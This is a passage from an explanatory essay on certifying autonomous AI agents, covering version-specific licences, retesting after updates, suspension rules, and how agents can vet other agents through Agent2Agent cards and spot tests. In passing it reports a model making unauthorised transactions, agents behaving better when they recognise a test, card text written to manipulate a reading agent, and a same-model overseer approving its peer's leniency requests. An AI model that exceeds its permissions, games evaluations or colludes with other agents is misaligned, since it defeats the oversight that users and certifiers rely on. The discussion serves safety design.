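A licence has to name the exact version of the model. A certificate for restraint carried over from its predecessor would have overstated how well GPT-6.1 Astra stays within its tasks. The licence also has to name the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games. It has to list the tools too, because an agent that can only read bank statements needs much less scrutiny than one that can send money.

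The setting includes the tasks, the people the agent serves and the rules it works under. A clinic can't use a certificate for renewing antidepressants in adults to judge how the agent would perform with children. The setting can also include the wording of the agent's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unauthorised transactions when OpenAI gave it a clear policy on asking for approval. An owner who deletes such a policy is therefore running a different agent from the one that passed.

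The Office's FAQ describes a Utah agreement as covering one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. That is narrower than most licences, but one product can go through several versions. Doctronic's proposal promises continuous improvement, with regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in the system's training. The version that treats the 1,250th patient may differ from the one that treated the first, but the bound of 0.24% is calculated as if they were the same. Mello warns of a related problem, scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original tool received.

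### When it should lapse

The simplest rule, that any change ends the certificate, would do harm even though it looks safe. If every update required another 250 physician reviews, a company that discovered a dangerous drug interaction would have a reason to delay the fix.

A better rule would match the amount of retesting to the change. The company could keep the cases that physicians have already reviewed and run each new version on them. If a small update changes the decision in six of 1,250 old cases, a physician can check those six for new mistakes in an afternoon. This doesn't test how the new version talks to patients, because the old conversations are fixed, so physicians should again review at least some of a new model's live decisions before they take effect. A new class of drugs should start again from the first stage, as Utah now requires for each group. The FDA already does something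 similar for AI devices by letting makers agree with it in advance on which changes they can make without a new application.

Certificates should also expire when the facts or rules an agent relies on change, even if the agent itself has not. A new drug warning or tax law can make a previously correct answer wrong. Utah's agreements last 12 months with at most two extensions, and the Office can end an agreement at any time. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the Office extended it.

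Finally, bad results should be enough to suspend a certificate, without proof of fault. A company could agree in advance that full review resumes the next day if its system matches physicians in fewer than 97% of cases in any month. Small samples would cause some false alarms. If physicians reviewed only 100 cases a month, a system with a true agreement rate of 98% would still fall below 97% in about one month in seven. But a false alarm only means a few weeks of extra reviews, which is much less serious than missing a real decline.

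### Agents that choose other agents

So far, people have decided which agent to rely on, but agents increasingly have to make this decision about each other. A shop's bookkeeping agent that receives a Canadian invoice might hire an agent that specialises in foreign tax, and the shop owner may never learn that a second agent was involved.

In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, an open standard for this kind of cooperation. Each agent has an "agent card", a short file that other software can read, with the agent's name, provider, version, skills and address. The provider writes the card, so the skills on it are the provider's own claims. A provider can add a digital signature, which proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent has the skills listed, such as foreign tax.

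How much a claim is worth depends on how often agents without the skill make it too. Suppose that 30% of the tax agents on offer are competent with foreign returns. All of those claim the skill, but so do 90% of the others, because claiming costs nothing. An agent that makes the claim is then competent with probability

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90),

or 32%, hardly better than before the bookkeeping agent read the card.

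Now suppose the bookkeeping agent first sends a few old returns whose correct answers it already has. If competent agents pass this test 95% of the time and incompetent ones pass it 10% of the time, there is an 82% chance that an agent that claims the skill and passes is competent. The bookkeeping agent can run this test without having the skill itself, just as Goldman's novice can check an expert's track record. It should mix the old returns in with new ones, because an agent that recognises a test can take more care with it.

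An autonomy certificate would spare buyers from each running their own tests. Feng and colleagues also suggest certifying systems of several agents. For this to work, the card would have to point to a record that the certifying body keeps. The buyer would also need some assurance that the version answering its request is the one that passed, because a provider could otherwise get an expensive model certified and then run a cheap one.

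The bookkeeping agent is also a worse judge than a person in some respects. A dishonest provider can write the text on its card to manipulate the agent that reads it. If the bookkeeping agent runs on the same model as the seller's agent, it is likely to find that agent's mistakes convincing, as when Claudius's chief executive approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency. A provider whose agent fails can also publish a new card under a new name the next day. A record of good work is therefore most useful when it belongs to a company that the shop owner could find and sue.
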